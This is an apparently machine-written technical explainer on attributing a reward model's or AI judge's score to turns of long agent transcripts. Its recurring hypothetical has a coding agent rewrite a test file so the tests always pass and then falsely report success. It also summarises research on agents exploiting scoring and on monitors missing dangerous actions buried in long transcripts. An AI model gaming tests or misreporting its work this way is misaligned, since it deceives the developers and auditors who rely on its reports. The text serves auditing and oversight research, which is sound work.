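# Explaining a reward model's score on a long multi-turn transcript

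## What is scored, and what counts as an explanation

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, it reads a file, runs a command or calls some other program, then uses the result to choose its next action. A run's transcript is the full record, in order, of the task, the agent's messages and reasoning, and its tool calls and their outputs. A turn is one message, or one action with its result, and a span is a continuous passage within a turn. Developers usually want a number for how good a finished run was, which they use to train agents, pick the best of several attempts, and rank competing agents.

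The score comes without reasons. An auditor, meaning a person or model that checks whether a run earned its reward, would like to know which turns produced the score. Researchers have several methods for this, and the results often disagree, partly because the methods differ and partly because people use the same words to ask different questions. The form an explanation can take depends on how the score was produced.

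### Four kinds of scorer

A reward model is a model that developers train to give a number for how good a response or transcript is. The usual kind is a language model with one small addition. For each token (a word or piece of a word) a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which also carries information about the tokens before it. The developer takes the hidden state at the last token and turns it into a single number with a weighted sum. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026), which rate answers for cultural propriety, follow the formula

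r = w · h_last + b

where h_last is the hidden state at the last real token, w a learned list of weights and b a learned constant. Whatever a transcript of a hundred turns contributes to the score has to pass through that one hidden state, and nothing in the formula refers to a turn.

Developers commonly train such a model on pairs of texts, together with a record of which one a rater preferred. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers text 1 to text 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the texts' scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers this point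 in its derivation, and the training objective in *OR Else* (2026) also leaves the zero of the scale undetermined. A score of 8 from such a model is therefore high or low only in comparison with another score from the same model, and explaining it always means explaining a difference between scores.

The same weighted sum can be applied to the hidden state of any earlier token, so one could track the score through the transcript and look for jumps. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that in ordinary reward models these intermediate scores are mostly noise, because training uses only the last one.

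A process reward model scores every step. In mathematical reasoning, annotators typically mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark from the problem and the steps so far. For an agent that uses tools, someone has to decide where a step ends. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning with several tools, tests four arrangements. A special marker token follows either each whole step or each of its smaller parts, and the tool's output is either included or left out. The model's output at the marker is the score. If the tool's output is included, the model can base its score on evidence of how the agent's decision turned out as well as on the decision itself.

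The meaning of a step score is also ambiguous. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes models that estimate whether the steps so far are correct from models that estimate the chance of eventual success. A correct first step on a hopeless task should score high with the first kind of model and low with the second.

Each step score depends on everything earlier in the transcript, so a list of step scores is not a full explanation, because each score needs explaining too. If the developer wants one number for the whole run, the rule for combining the step scores matters as much as the scores themselves. An average takes every step into account, whereas a minimum depends only on the worst step.

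A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to read a transcript and return a verdict, often after writing out its reasons. The score is then part of the generated text. In the notation of *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, the model produces the score s with probability π(s | q, o), where q is the input and o is the reasoning it has just written. The reasoning can influence the score because it comes first, but the transcript can also affect the score directly because it is still in the model's context. Pan and colleagues count the visible rationale as an advantage over a bare number, though the size of that advantage depends on whether the rationale matches what influenced the score.

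Some judges write nothing, and their score is the probability they assign to the word "yes". Others compare two transcripts and return a preference, so there is no number to divide up. The judge's input also matters. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave all the scorers in their benchmark the tool descriptions, the conversation, and the complete sequence of thoughts, tool calls and outputs. If a developer removes the tool outputs to save space, nothing in them can have affected the verdict.

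A verifier is a program that scores the final state of the environment and does not read the transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as R = V(env_T), where V is the verifier and env_T is the environment after the last step, T. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very large software tasks, scores the files and programs that the agent leaves behind and ignores the commands that produced them. Deleting a turn from the record of such a run cannot change the reward. Measuring what the turn contributed would require restoring the environment to its state before that turn and running the agent onward without it, which takes far more computation and answers a somewhat different question.

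Some rewards combine more than one kind of scoring. On several of the *SWE-Marathon* tasks that involve a user interface, the reward is the lower of two results, one from automatic tests and one from an AI agent that operates the interface. If the tests pass but the interface fails, the agent's result determines the reward, so explaining the test results doesn't explain the score.

### How long the transcripts are

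The 32,370 completed agent runs in *Interlock* (2026) average 84,292 tokens, with about 28 agent turns and 42 tool calls, and one run in twenty is longer than 171,000 tokens. Coding agents tend to take more turns. In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of what such agents cost to run, the median length is between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and the software around it. Most tool outputs are small, with medians of 118 to 286 tokens, but the largest has more than 33,000. A method that treats each turn of a coding transcript as one unit will therefore compare pieces of very unequal size.

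Transcripts can be much shorter or longer than this. Those that Wang, Hu and colleagues used average 10.6 turns, while those from the research agents that Li and colleagues studied have a median of 264 commands and over a million characters. Desai and colleagues report a median of 7.6 million tokens per run, but that total counts the same text again each time the software sends it back to the model. The model wrote only about 0.5 percent of those tokens.

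Reward models often learn from text far shorter than an agent's transcript. *CRISP* trained its reward models on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, and *OR Else* trained its reward model on at most 512. The average run in *Interlock* is about forty times as long as the 2,048-token limit. Applying such a model to an agent's transcript would mean either cutting the transcript or relying on the model at lengths outside its training data.

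### A run with four turns

Real transcripts are too long, and real judges too opaque, for anyone to check an explanation by hand, but a toy case is simple enough to check. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent changes the tests and leaves the bug in place. A judge then scores the run by the following rule.

| Part of the transcript | What happens | What the judge's rule adds |
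|---|---|---|
| Task text | The user asks for the fix | 2 points |
| T1 | The agent reads the code | 1 point if present |
| T2 | The agent edits the test file so that it always passes | Nothing |
| T3 | The agent runs the tests, and the output shows them passing | 5 points if T3 or T4 or both are present |
| T4 | The agent reports success | Covered by the same 5 points |

The full transcript scores 8. The judge awards the 5 points for evidence of success if either piece of evidence is present, and awards them only once if both are. A verifier that ran the agent's own test file would make the same error, but one that ran a clean copy of the tests would detect that the bug remained.

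The question "Which turn drove the score of 8?" has at least three answers, because "drove" can refer to the judge, the task or the training process.

### What moved the judge

Score attribution means assigning to each turn or span its share in the score that a given judge gave to a given transcript. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the general form of the problem. There is a function f, here the judge, and an input x made of parts, here the turns. The quantity to divide among the parts is

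f(x) − f(x′)

where x′ is the baseline, the neutral content that stands in for whatever one takes away. Every method of this type needs a baseline, even if nobody mentions it. For a reward model with an arbitrary zero it could hardly be otherwise.

If the baseline in the example is the task text alone, it scores 2, which leaves 6 points to explain. T1 accounts for 1 and T2 for none. The other 5 belong to T3 and T4 jointly. Either turn is enough to earn all 5 without the other, so the scoring rule does not determine how to split them. Different methods split them differently, and these splits are all consistent with how the judge scores.

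Text has no obvious neutral content either. One can delete a turn or replace it with a placeholder or a harmless turn. If T3 is deleted, the agent announces success without having run anything, and a real judge might react to that oddity as well as to the missing test results. Sarpong and Commey conclude from the wider literature that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods and four tasks, in which two methods' rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5.

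An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what moved the score. Suppose the judge in the example had written that the agent "fixed the bug with a careful edit". That would sound plausible but be unfaithful, because the edit added nothing to the score. A faithful explanation would name the passing tests and the report of success, and it would be fully faithful even though the score was undeserved. Faithfulness is hard to measure when nobody has the judge's rule to compare with, and Sarpong and Commey note that empirical evaluations have reached incompatible conclusions about which methods are most faithful.

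### What made the task fail

Failure attribution looks for the step whose error made the task fail, regardless of any judge's assessment. The motivating case in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) is a run of dozens or hundreds of steps in which one early decision introduces the fatal error.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an error in a failed run as decisive if replacing that action with a correct one makes the run succeed. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones can adjust. When several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. The *DeFA* method (2026) includes a check that a correct alternative was feasible at that step.

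In the four-turn run, the decisive error is at T2. If the agent had repaired the code there, the tests would have passed legitimately and the report would have been true. T4 contains a false statement, but a truthful report would not have fixed the bug. Identifying the decisive error doesn't depend on the judge's score of 8. The two questions also differ in when they apply, since any score can be attributed relative to some baseline, but a successful run has no decisive error.

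A failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. In one example from *DeFA*, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent misuses it in a comparison at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. Both the method and the human annotation place the error at step 16. Although the definition describes an experiment, annotators read the logs and imagine the corrected run instead of running it. The three experts who labeled the dataset of Zhang and colleagues each marked between 15 and 30 percent of their labels as uncertain.

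### What training should reinforce

Credit assignment divides a final reward among earlier actions so that training strengthens the right ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, starts with the crudest solution, which is to give every token in the run the same credit. The popular training method GRPO does this. If a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it get the same penalty. In the four-turn example, a developer who trained on the judge's score this way would reinforce the test edit and the reading of the code equally.

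A finer approach compares the action with an alternative. One restores the state just before the turn, tries both actions, lets the agent continue in the same way from each, and takes the expected difference:

credit = E[R(run with the actual action) − R(run with the reference action)]

Zhang stresses that the result depends on the reference action, how the run continues and the source of the reward. Compared with making no edit, T2 gets a large positive credit, because without it the tests fail and the agent has no success to show or report. Compared with a genuine repair, it gets no credit, since the judge would have given that run an 8 too. If the reward came from a verifier with a clean copy of the tests, T2's credit relative to a genuine repair would be negative.

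The transcript is not always enough to determine how much credit an action deserves. Zhang proves that a text log may not even show whether the credit is positive or negative. For example, an agent might always succeed, using action A in half its runs and B in the other half, depending on a condition that the log does not record. If A would have worked in every run, but B only in the runs where the agent used it, then A deserves positive credit relative to B. If the reverse is true, A deserves negative credit, even though the log is identical.

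So the turn that matters most is T3 or T4 for the judge and T2 for the task. For training, either all four turns count equally or T2 stands out as the action that made the reward possible, depending on the method.

### Reward hacking

T2 is a case of reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true objective r*, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy r̃ that training uses instead. The proxy compresses a complicated aim into a simple signal, so very different behaviors can receive the same score, as the honest repair and the doctored test file do here. Strong optimization then favors whichever behavior is easier. The survey puts rewriting tests in the most drastic of its four classes, in which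 the agent alters the environment that the measurement relies on.

Skalse and colleagues, in a formal definition quoted by the same survey, define hacking in terms of optimization, as occurring when improving the proxy lowers the expected true reward. An auditor with a single transcript needs a definition that can be applied to that transcript. Li and colleagues treat hacking as a property of how the agent obtained its reward, and note that it can therefore be judged only from the transcript, not from R alone. Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 runs and found that 13.8 percent contained at least one action that looked like an attempt to exploit the scoring, and 10.2 percent ended with a clear bypass in the submitted work. Their defenses caught every bypass they identified, so none of these earned a reward. The audit would have missed any exploit that left no trace, so they regard the rates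 as lower bounds.

In the four-turn run, a faithful score attribution leads an auditor away from the hack. The hack is in T2, which has a share of zero. An auditor who opened only the turns with the largest shares would find passing tests and a report that agrees with them. To reach T2, the auditor has to ask why the tests in T3 passed. The answer depends on the environment, so the auditor can't find it by dividing up the judge's 8 points.

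## How length and position change the score itself

The toy judge in the four-turn run would still award 8 points if someone added a hundred harmless turns or moved the report of success to the beginning. With real reward models and judges, though, the same passage can change the score by different amounts depending on its position and how much text surrounds it. An attribution reflects these sensitivities, so a turn's share of the score applies only to that turn in that position, in a transcript of that length.

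### Accuracy on long inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 test items with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The scorer chooses the better of two answers to a question about a long text in 1,000 items, and ranks two to four answers in the other 900. To make some answers worse, the researchers removed relevant documents, cut the text or added distracting material before a model wrote the answer. Because the source text is long and the answers are comparatively short, the benchmark tests whether a scorer can check a claim against a long record, which is one part of judging a transcript.

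In a pilot with four judges and two kinds of task, most of the judges did well on texts under 1,000 tokens, but all four were right less than half the time at 4,000 tokens. The results on the full set of pairs were more mixed. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 74.9 percent of the pairs in the 4,000-token group and 36.5 percent in the 128,000-token group. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, fell from 65.4 to 0.8 percent. Over the same range, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.9 to 80.9 percent and Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61.4 to 80.8 percent.

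Random guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so guessing can't explain 0.8 percent. Tang and colleagues attribute scores below chance mainly to judges that stopped giving their verdict in the required format. They also found judges whose written explanation contradicted their verdict. An auditor has nothing to attribute when there is no verdict, but can still attribute a verdict that the explanation contradicts, though not by reading the explanation.

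The rising scores are also hard to interpret because the mix of tasks changes with length. Of the 140 safety items, 107 are in the longest group and none are in the three shortest. A judge's score could therefore rise with length because the judge is better at the kinds of tasks in the longer groups.

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, comes closer to an agent's transcript. It tested 13 language models as judges on 2,400 items of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each item shows how a model worked through a long input in pieces, updating its notes after each piece. The judge sees the input, two such records and their outcomes, and picks the better record. In some pairs only one record leads to a correct answer, while in others both do, but one set of notes is redundant or incomplete.

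Four models appear in the length results of both benchmarks:

| Judge | Long-RewardBench, 8K → 128K tokens | MemoryRewardBench, 8K → 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.7% → 36.5% | 65.4% → 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.1% → 80.8% | 55.1% → 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.2% → 25.2% | 59.0% → 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% → 49.6% | 45.1% → 26.4% |

Only Llama-3.3-70B does much worse on both benchmarks as length increases. Qwen2.5-72B gains 24 points on one and loses about 10 on the other, while Llama-3.1-8B holds steady on the first and loses 19 on the second. Robustness to length thus depends on the task as well as the model, and a judge that does well on long documents may do poorly on long records of work. Model size is also a poor guide, since Qwen3-8B is far more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B on the longest items in *MemoryRewardBench*. The strongest judge on that benchmark, Claude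 Opus 4.5, scored 70.9 percent at 8,000 tokens, nearly 80 at 16,000 and 68.8 at 128,000. *MemoryRewardBench* also counts an unreadable verdict as an error.

Training can correct much of the weakness on long inputs. In *LongRM*, Tang and colleagues built training examples by extracting the relevant passages, having a strong model judge that short text, and then padding it to its full length with the discarded material. After two stages of training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in the 128,000-token group rose from 25.2 to 87.0 percent, although its average on RewardBench, a standard test with short inputs, fell from 81.5 to 78.1. The method assumes that irrelevant padding should not change a judgment. On the same assumption, one can test any scorer by adding such padding and checking whether its judgment changes.

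### Accuracy on tool-using agents

Unlike those two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' Plan-RewardBench contains ordinary agent runs. It has 1,171 pairs of runs with 2 to 64 turns. The better and worse run in a pair are usually of similar length, so a scorer cannot do well just by preferring the longer one. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0 percent across the benchmark's seven categories, and the best scalar reward model, which returns only a number, averaged 69.2 percent.

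Whether judges or scalar models lose more accuracy on long transcripts depends on whether length is measured in tokens or turns. Accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several scorers do worse than chance. Judges decline more steeply than scalar models as the token count rises, but scalar models decline more as the number of turns rises. Between runs of 16 to 20 turns and runs of more than 30, average accuracy falls from 64.8 to 52.0 percent for scalar models and from 71.8 to 65.8 percent for judges.

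This is partly because a judge in this benchmark reads both runs at once, while a scalar model reads one at a time. The longest single run, including the tool descriptions, has 29,622 tokens, so any input above 32,000 tokens must contain two runs. The collapse at that length therefore happens when a judge compares two transcripts in one prompt, and a judge that scored each run separately might avoid it.

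The groups by turn count also differ in content. Runs in which no tool is useful average 2.2 turns, while the harder planning tasks with several user requests average 20.9. Accuracy is lower on the shortest runs than on runs of 16 to 20 turns, so length is probably not the only influence. Plan-RewardBench also provides little evidence about very long runs, because the average run in each of its categories has fewer than 7,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the *Interlock* average.

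Length can also influence a score directly, by making the agent look more diligent. Wang and colleagues found that when no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered straight away. A faithful attribution would then give the extra turns a positive share of the score, even though they added nothing to the answer.

### Where a passage stands

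To find out which passages a scorer misses, researchers have to control where the important passage is, because accuracy over whole transcripts does not show this. Martin and Roger did this in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026) with three of the strongest models then available, Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. Each model read a coding agent's transcript and judged whether it contained a dangerous action. The models missed such actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they occurred on their own.

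Recall, the share of dangerous actions detected, was lowest when the action was in the middle of the transcript. In one test without extended reasoning, placing 500,000 harmless tokens before the action and 100,000 after it reduced recall to about 5 percent. Extended reasoning made Opus 4.6 much more resistant to this drop. Periodic reminders of what to look for helped the models detect obvious actions but did little for subtle ones. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts to keep false alarms on harmless transcripts below 2 percent, but they didn't measure the exact rate. Comparisons between lengths for one model are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models.

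These are yes-or-no classifications, but missed actions also affect score attribution. A dangerous action that the judge misses gets a share of zero, as the test edit did in the four-turn run.

Position effects do not always have their low point in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models whose context windows, the longest inputs they accept, ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The researchers placed a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked true-or-false questions about it. They varied the total length from 6 to 100 percent of each model's window and measured two differences in accuracy:

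primacy = accuracy(beginning) − accuracy(middle)

recency = accuracy(end) − accuracy(middle)

Passages at the beginning and end usually had an advantage over those in the middle when the input filled no more than about half the context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of the beginning faded, and for simple retrieval it became a disadvantage, while the end kept its advantage. In a nearly full window, a passage did better the closer it was to the end. This helps reconcile earlier studies, because those that found a weak middle had mostly used inputs that filled less than half the window.

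The two sets of results are not fully consistent. A 600,000-token input fills more than half of a window of about a million tokens, so recall should be lowest at the beginning if the older models' pattern held, but Martin and Roger found it was lowest in the middle. The studies used different models, tasks and kinds of padding, and either could be a poor guide to a particular judge. Both show that a measurement at one length can't establish how position affects a model.

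Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affects finding a fact or reasoning about it. They paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about only a fact needed to answer it. Llama-3.1-70B answered 76 percent of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the simpler question right, and 42 percent when it did not. Position made much less difference when the model had found the fact. None of these experiments involved scoring, but if judges behave the same way, a badly placed turn has little influence mainly because the judge fails to find it, and a prompt that points to the turn could restore its effect.

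The order in which two transcripts appear can also affect how a judge compares them. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang and colleagues had judges compare the same two records in both orders. When only one record had a correct outcome, the judges mostly kept their preference. When both outcomes were correct and the verdict had to rest on the quality of the intermediate turns, they tended to favor whichever record came first. Most of the judges in a further test also became inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens.

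Text at the end of a transcript doesn't always have a strong influence on the score either. In the Plan-RewardBench safety tasks, Wang and colleagues report that judges often failed to penalize a final violation after a series of successful, harmless turns. A judge that simply favored recent text should have reacted strongly to the violation. However, this observation comes from reading the judges' errors, and the researchers did not move the violation to test whether its position caused them.

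### Earlier verdicts in the same context

Judgments within a transcript, such as test results, a reviewer's comments or an earlier score, may also influence a judge in ways that have little to do with their position. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied a related situation, in which a model judges many separate items one after another in the same conversation. Over 84,088 calls, 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments or meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers.

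The history changed the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. The standardized effect (the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) was small, at d = −0.17, and was about the same after 5 earlier turns as after 50. Still, the most common answer changed in 15.3 percent of the combinations of model, item and history. The probabilities shifted roughly twice as much on items where a model was initially uncertain as on items it always answered the same way.

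The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit interprets the negative average as a move toward "no". But under the paper's formula, a negative value after a mostly "no" history means a move away from "no". A follow-up on code review measured the probability of the answer's first word and found that "yes" became more likely after both kinds of history. The study is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but weaker evidence that later verdicts shift toward agreeing with earlier ones.

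Position made no detectable difference when Temkit put five one-sided turns at the beginning of a 50-turn conversation (average shift −0.36), at the end (−0.39), or spread through it (−0.38). The test covered only two small models and only code review. It also involved judging many items in one conversation, where the earlier answers set a pattern and the item under judgment always comes last. In a single agent's transcript, the turns themselves are being judged, so the result doesn't show whether a recency effect exists within one transcript.

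*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) examined how seeing an earlier score for the same piece of work affects a judge's rating. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In another, it also said that the text was a revision and gave the attempt number and a randomly drawn prior score below 4. Across 185,271 valid ratings, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included this information.

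The effect varied widely. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points on average and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. More detailed tests on a few combinations of model and task suggested that adding the note mattered much more than whether the prior score in it was, say, 1 or 3. The note also gave the attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to the score. They tested only prior scores below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high prior score would raise ratings. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor telling it to ignore the note reduced the effect in the case they tested.

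Code review showed the largest shift in *AMEL* but the smallest in the anchoring experiment, so a developer can't assume that technical work is safe from either effect. A developer who wants an independent score should score each transcript in a new conversation, with any earlier scores removed. If an earlier score has to stay, the attribution should treat it as a separate passage, because it may account for part of the result.

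### Proposed causes

Most explanations for position effects start with the causal mask, which in most language models lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. The first tokens therefore contribute to the hidden states of every later token, and later layers pass those contributions on. Temkit cites an argument by Chowdhury that this structure gives a model U-shaped attention, strongest at the beginning and the end, before any training.

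A small calculation shows how that can happen. Treat the four turns T1 to T4 as single tokens. In each layer, let a token's new state be half its own old state plus half the average of the old states of itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers, the last token's state contains the four turns in these proportions:

| T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

T1 has a large share because the states of T2, T3 and T4 each already contain some of it. T4 has a large share because half of the last token's own state carries over at every layer. Without the carry-over, averaging alone gives proportions of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, so T4 loses its advantage. These proportions don't depend on the content of the turns. Trained models learn to attend to some tokens more than others, which can strengthen the pattern or cancel it.

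The position encoding, which tells the model where each token stands, is another likely cause. In the common rotary method, the model rotates each token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position. The match between a token at position m and an earlier one at position n then depends on their positions only through the distance between them:

match = qᵀ R(m − n) k

Here q is a vector representing the information relevant to the later token, k is a vector representing the information available from the earlier token, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. Inserting 1,000 harmless tokens between the two changes the match even though both tokens stay the same. The encoding tends to favor nearby tokens, and a model may match tokens poorly at distances longer than any in its training data.

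Developers can rescale the angles so that long distances fall within the range used in training. *LongRM* (Tang et al.) tested one such method, YaRN, to extend a judge's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy improved somewhat on long inputs but fell markedly on short ones, and the judge still showed a strong length bias at 128,000 tokens.

Training data probably contributes too. Veseli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the weak middle may be most pronounced in shorter inputs because models see more short sequences in pretraining, or because such patterns are more common in short texts. Further training produced large gains in *LongRM*, so architecture alone does not determine a model's accuracy at a given length, though the gains don't show which of these causes the training overcame.

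### Moving and padding an unchanged passage

An auditor does not need to know the cause to measure the effect on a particular scorer. The basic idea is the one Veseli and colleagues used, which is to keep a passage word for word the same, change only its place or the amount of text around it, and score again. Comparing the raw scores is not enough, because rearranging or padding a transcript can change its score even if the passage has no influence. Each version therefore needs a control in which a neutral passage of the same length stands in the same place. The effect of the passage at place k is

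E(k) = score(passage at k) − score(neutral passage at k)

and the position effect is the difference between two such values, for example E(end) − E(beginning). Subtracting the control also removes the arbitrary zero of a reward model's scale.

Suppose the agent in the four-turn run had written a separate note admitting that it changed the test file, and that a judge gave these invented scores:

| Place of the note | With the admission | With a neutral note | Effect of the admission |
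|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| End | 3 | 7 | −4 |

The admission lowers the score by 2 points when it comes at the beginning and by 4 when it comes at the end, so the position effect is −2. Comparing only the two transcripts with the admission would show a drop of 3 points, but 1 of those points comes from the rearrangement itself.

Most turns are harder to move than a separate note. If the test results in T3 came before the edit in T2, the transcript would no longer make sense, and that might affect the judge's score. For such turns, it is better to keep the order and add harmless turns before or after the run. Padding before the run lengthens the input without changing the passage's distance from the end, while padding after it increases both. If only padding after the run weakens the passage's effect on the score, distance from the end is the likely reason. If both kinds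 weaken it equally, total length is a better explanation.

The padding should not contain verdicts. When Temkit replaced balanced yes-or-no judgments with factual questions and answers in a control experiment, the shift in GPT-4.1 Nano's answers shrank from −0.30 to −0.05. Harmless turns from unrelated runs would look more natural in an agent's transcript, but they should contain no test results, reviews or scores. The auditor should test several passages and at least three positions. Lengths should be set as fractions of the context window, such as a quarter, a half and nearly all of it, because the pattern can change between them. With judges, the auditor also has to repeat each scoring to separate the effect from random variation, count unreadable verdicts separately, and swap the order of the transcripts if the judge compares two.

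Direct evidence is most limited for scalar reward models. They compute the score from the last token, so they could plausibly favor recent text, but this design alone does not establish that they do. Plan-RewardBench shows that such models do little better than chance on runs of more than 30 turns, but it does not show which turns they overlooked. *LongRM* reports results for two scalar models by task, not by length. The experiments that moved passages around, by Veseli and colleagues, Martin and Roger and Temkit, all used models that generate text. None of these studies moved an unchanged passage within the input of a scalar reward model. Gradient-based attributions cannot substitute for this test because they have their own position effects.

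The test is easier with a scalar model than with a judge, because the scalar model always returns a number and does not sample its answer. Testing two versions of the passage in three places requires six scores per transcript at each length. Before running the test, the auditor should check whether the scoring software truncates long inputs. If it does, a passage beyond the limit never reaches the model, and the result looks like an extreme position effect.

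## Removing or rewriting turns and scoring again

The most direct way to find out whether a turn affected the score is to remove the turn and score the transcript again. This requires only the scores, not the model's internals, so it works with any scorer that reads the transcript. However, the result depends on which other turns remain, and a transcript with a gap may get an odd score for reasons that have little to do with the missing turn.

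### Removing one turn at a time

Leave-one-out means removing one turn, scoring the rest, and taking the change as that turn's contribution. Let N be the set of all n turns, and let v(S) be the score of a transcript that contains the task text and only the turns in the set S, in their original order. The contribution of turn i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

In the four-turn run, the full transcript scores 8. Removing T1, in which the agent reads the code, lowers the score to 7. Removing T2, the edit to the test file, leaves it at 8. Either the test results in T3 or the report of success in T4 is enough to earn the 5 points, so removing only one of them also leaves the score at 8. The contributions of T1 to T4 are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 0.

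These leave-one-out values sum to only 1 of the 6 points to explain, because T3 and T4 each make the other redundant. Removing both lowers the score to 3. Long transcripts probably contain a lot of this redundancy, since an agent may run the same tests several times and then describe the results. A leave-one-out value of zero therefore means only that the score stays the same when that turn alone is removed.

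The reverse test adds a single turn to the task text. It gives 1, 0, 5 and 5, which sum to 11 because it counts the same 5 points twice. It fails in the opposite case, where two turns earn points only together. If the judge awarded the 5 points only when the transcript contained both test results and a report, this test would give each turn zero, because neither would add anything alone.

### Averaging over every order

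The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids both errors by adding the turns one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each turn adds:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of turns that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of turns in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the turns in which exactly the turns in S come before i. These orderings are used only in the calculation, and the turns in S keep their original sequence in the transcript.

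T1 always adds 1 point and T2 always adds nothing, so their values are 1 and 0. T3 adds 5 points if T4 is absent and nothing if T4 is present. Four sets contain neither T3 nor T4. The empty set has a weight of 1/4, and {T1}, {T2} and {T1, T2} have a weight of 1/12 each, for a total of 1/2. T3 and T4 therefore get 2.5 points each, and the four values sum to 6.

The table compares the three calculations for the original judge and for a judge that requires both pieces of evidence.

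| Judge's rule for the 5 points | Calculation | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 or T4 is enough | Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T3 or T4 is enough | Adding one turn alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| T3 or T4 is enough | Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Both are necessary | Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Both are necessary | Adding one turn alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
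| Both are necessary | Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

The Shapley values are the same for both judges, so an auditor can't use them to determine whether either piece of evidence would have been enough. Leave-one-out results show this using scores that an exact Shapley calculation already includes, so it makes sense to report both.

Every row gives the hack, T2, a share of zero, which is faithful to a judge that ignored the edit.

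T2's share is zero only if the baseline is treated correctly. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley formula to reward models and sets the value of the empty set to zero, so that the shares sum to the whole reward. Doing this in the four-turn run, where the task text alone scores 2, would spread those 2 points evenly over the turns and give T2 a share of 0.5. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the added amount would be too. Using the actual score of the task text as v(∅) avoids this.

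### The number of scorings

For a transcript with n turns, leave-one-out requires scoring n + 1 versions, while the exact Shapley value requires scoring 2ⁿ, one for every subset of the turns. That is 5 versus 16 for the four-turn run, and 29 versus more than 268 million for a run with 28 turns, the average in *Interlock*.

The usual solution is to sample orders at random and average over them. For a transcript of n turns, L orders take L(n + 1) scorings, so 20 orders of 28 turns take 580. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot control, compared such estimates with exact values in a simulated game small enough to calculate them. The error fell steadily as the number of orders rose from 2 to 512. Choosing how many times to repeat each scoring with a noisy judge is a separate problem.

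Even 580 scorings take a lot of compute when each one processes a transcript. If the turns of an 84,292-token run are about equally long, the scorer must process roughly 2.4 million tokens for leave-one-out and about 24 million for 20 sampled orders.

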